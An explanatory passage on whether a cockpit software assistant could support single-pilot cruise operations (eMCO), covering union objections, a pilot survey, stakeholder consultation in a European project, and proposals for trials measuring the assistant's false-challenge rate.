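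ALPA replies that other countries should improve their rules on rest instead of removing a pilot. It argues that software cannot replace two people who cross-check, coordinate and decide together. Improving rest rules is a different remedy for fatigue, but it does not settle whether eMCO with a good assistant would be safe. That depends on how well the assistant's checks compare with a colleague's, which a trial could measure.

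Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to operate and unions represent people whose jobs could disappear. But in the survey by Kranich and colleagues, pilots who felt less secure in their jobs were not significantly more opposed to smaller crews. The survey had 125 respondents and a fairly weak measure of job insecurity, so it is only modest evidence that pilots' safety concerns are sincere.

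The subject was so sensitive that the European project limited its public communication. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, the airlines' association IATA and two international pilots' organisations among those consulted. But in 2023 EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their website, and they also avoided social media and public conferences. In a trial of an assistant, researchers could reduce suspicion by having manufacturers and unions agree on the planted errors, the measures and the pass mark before any pilot flies. They should publish the results, whichever side those results support.

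For now, the most realistic design to submit for approval is an assistant that works alongside two pilots. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA have agreed to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck technology. An airline could first run the assistant silently on ordinary flights and record what it would have said. If 3,000 independent flights produced no false challenge, the upper limit on the false-challenge rate would be about one in every 1,000 flights.

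Flights with two pilots would also show whether the assistant catches errors that both pilots miss. They would show much less about how well a lone pilot checks the assistant, because the second pilot might catch the assistant's wrong proposals first. A manufacturer that later wanted approval for eMCO would still need the simulator trial with one pilot at the controls.
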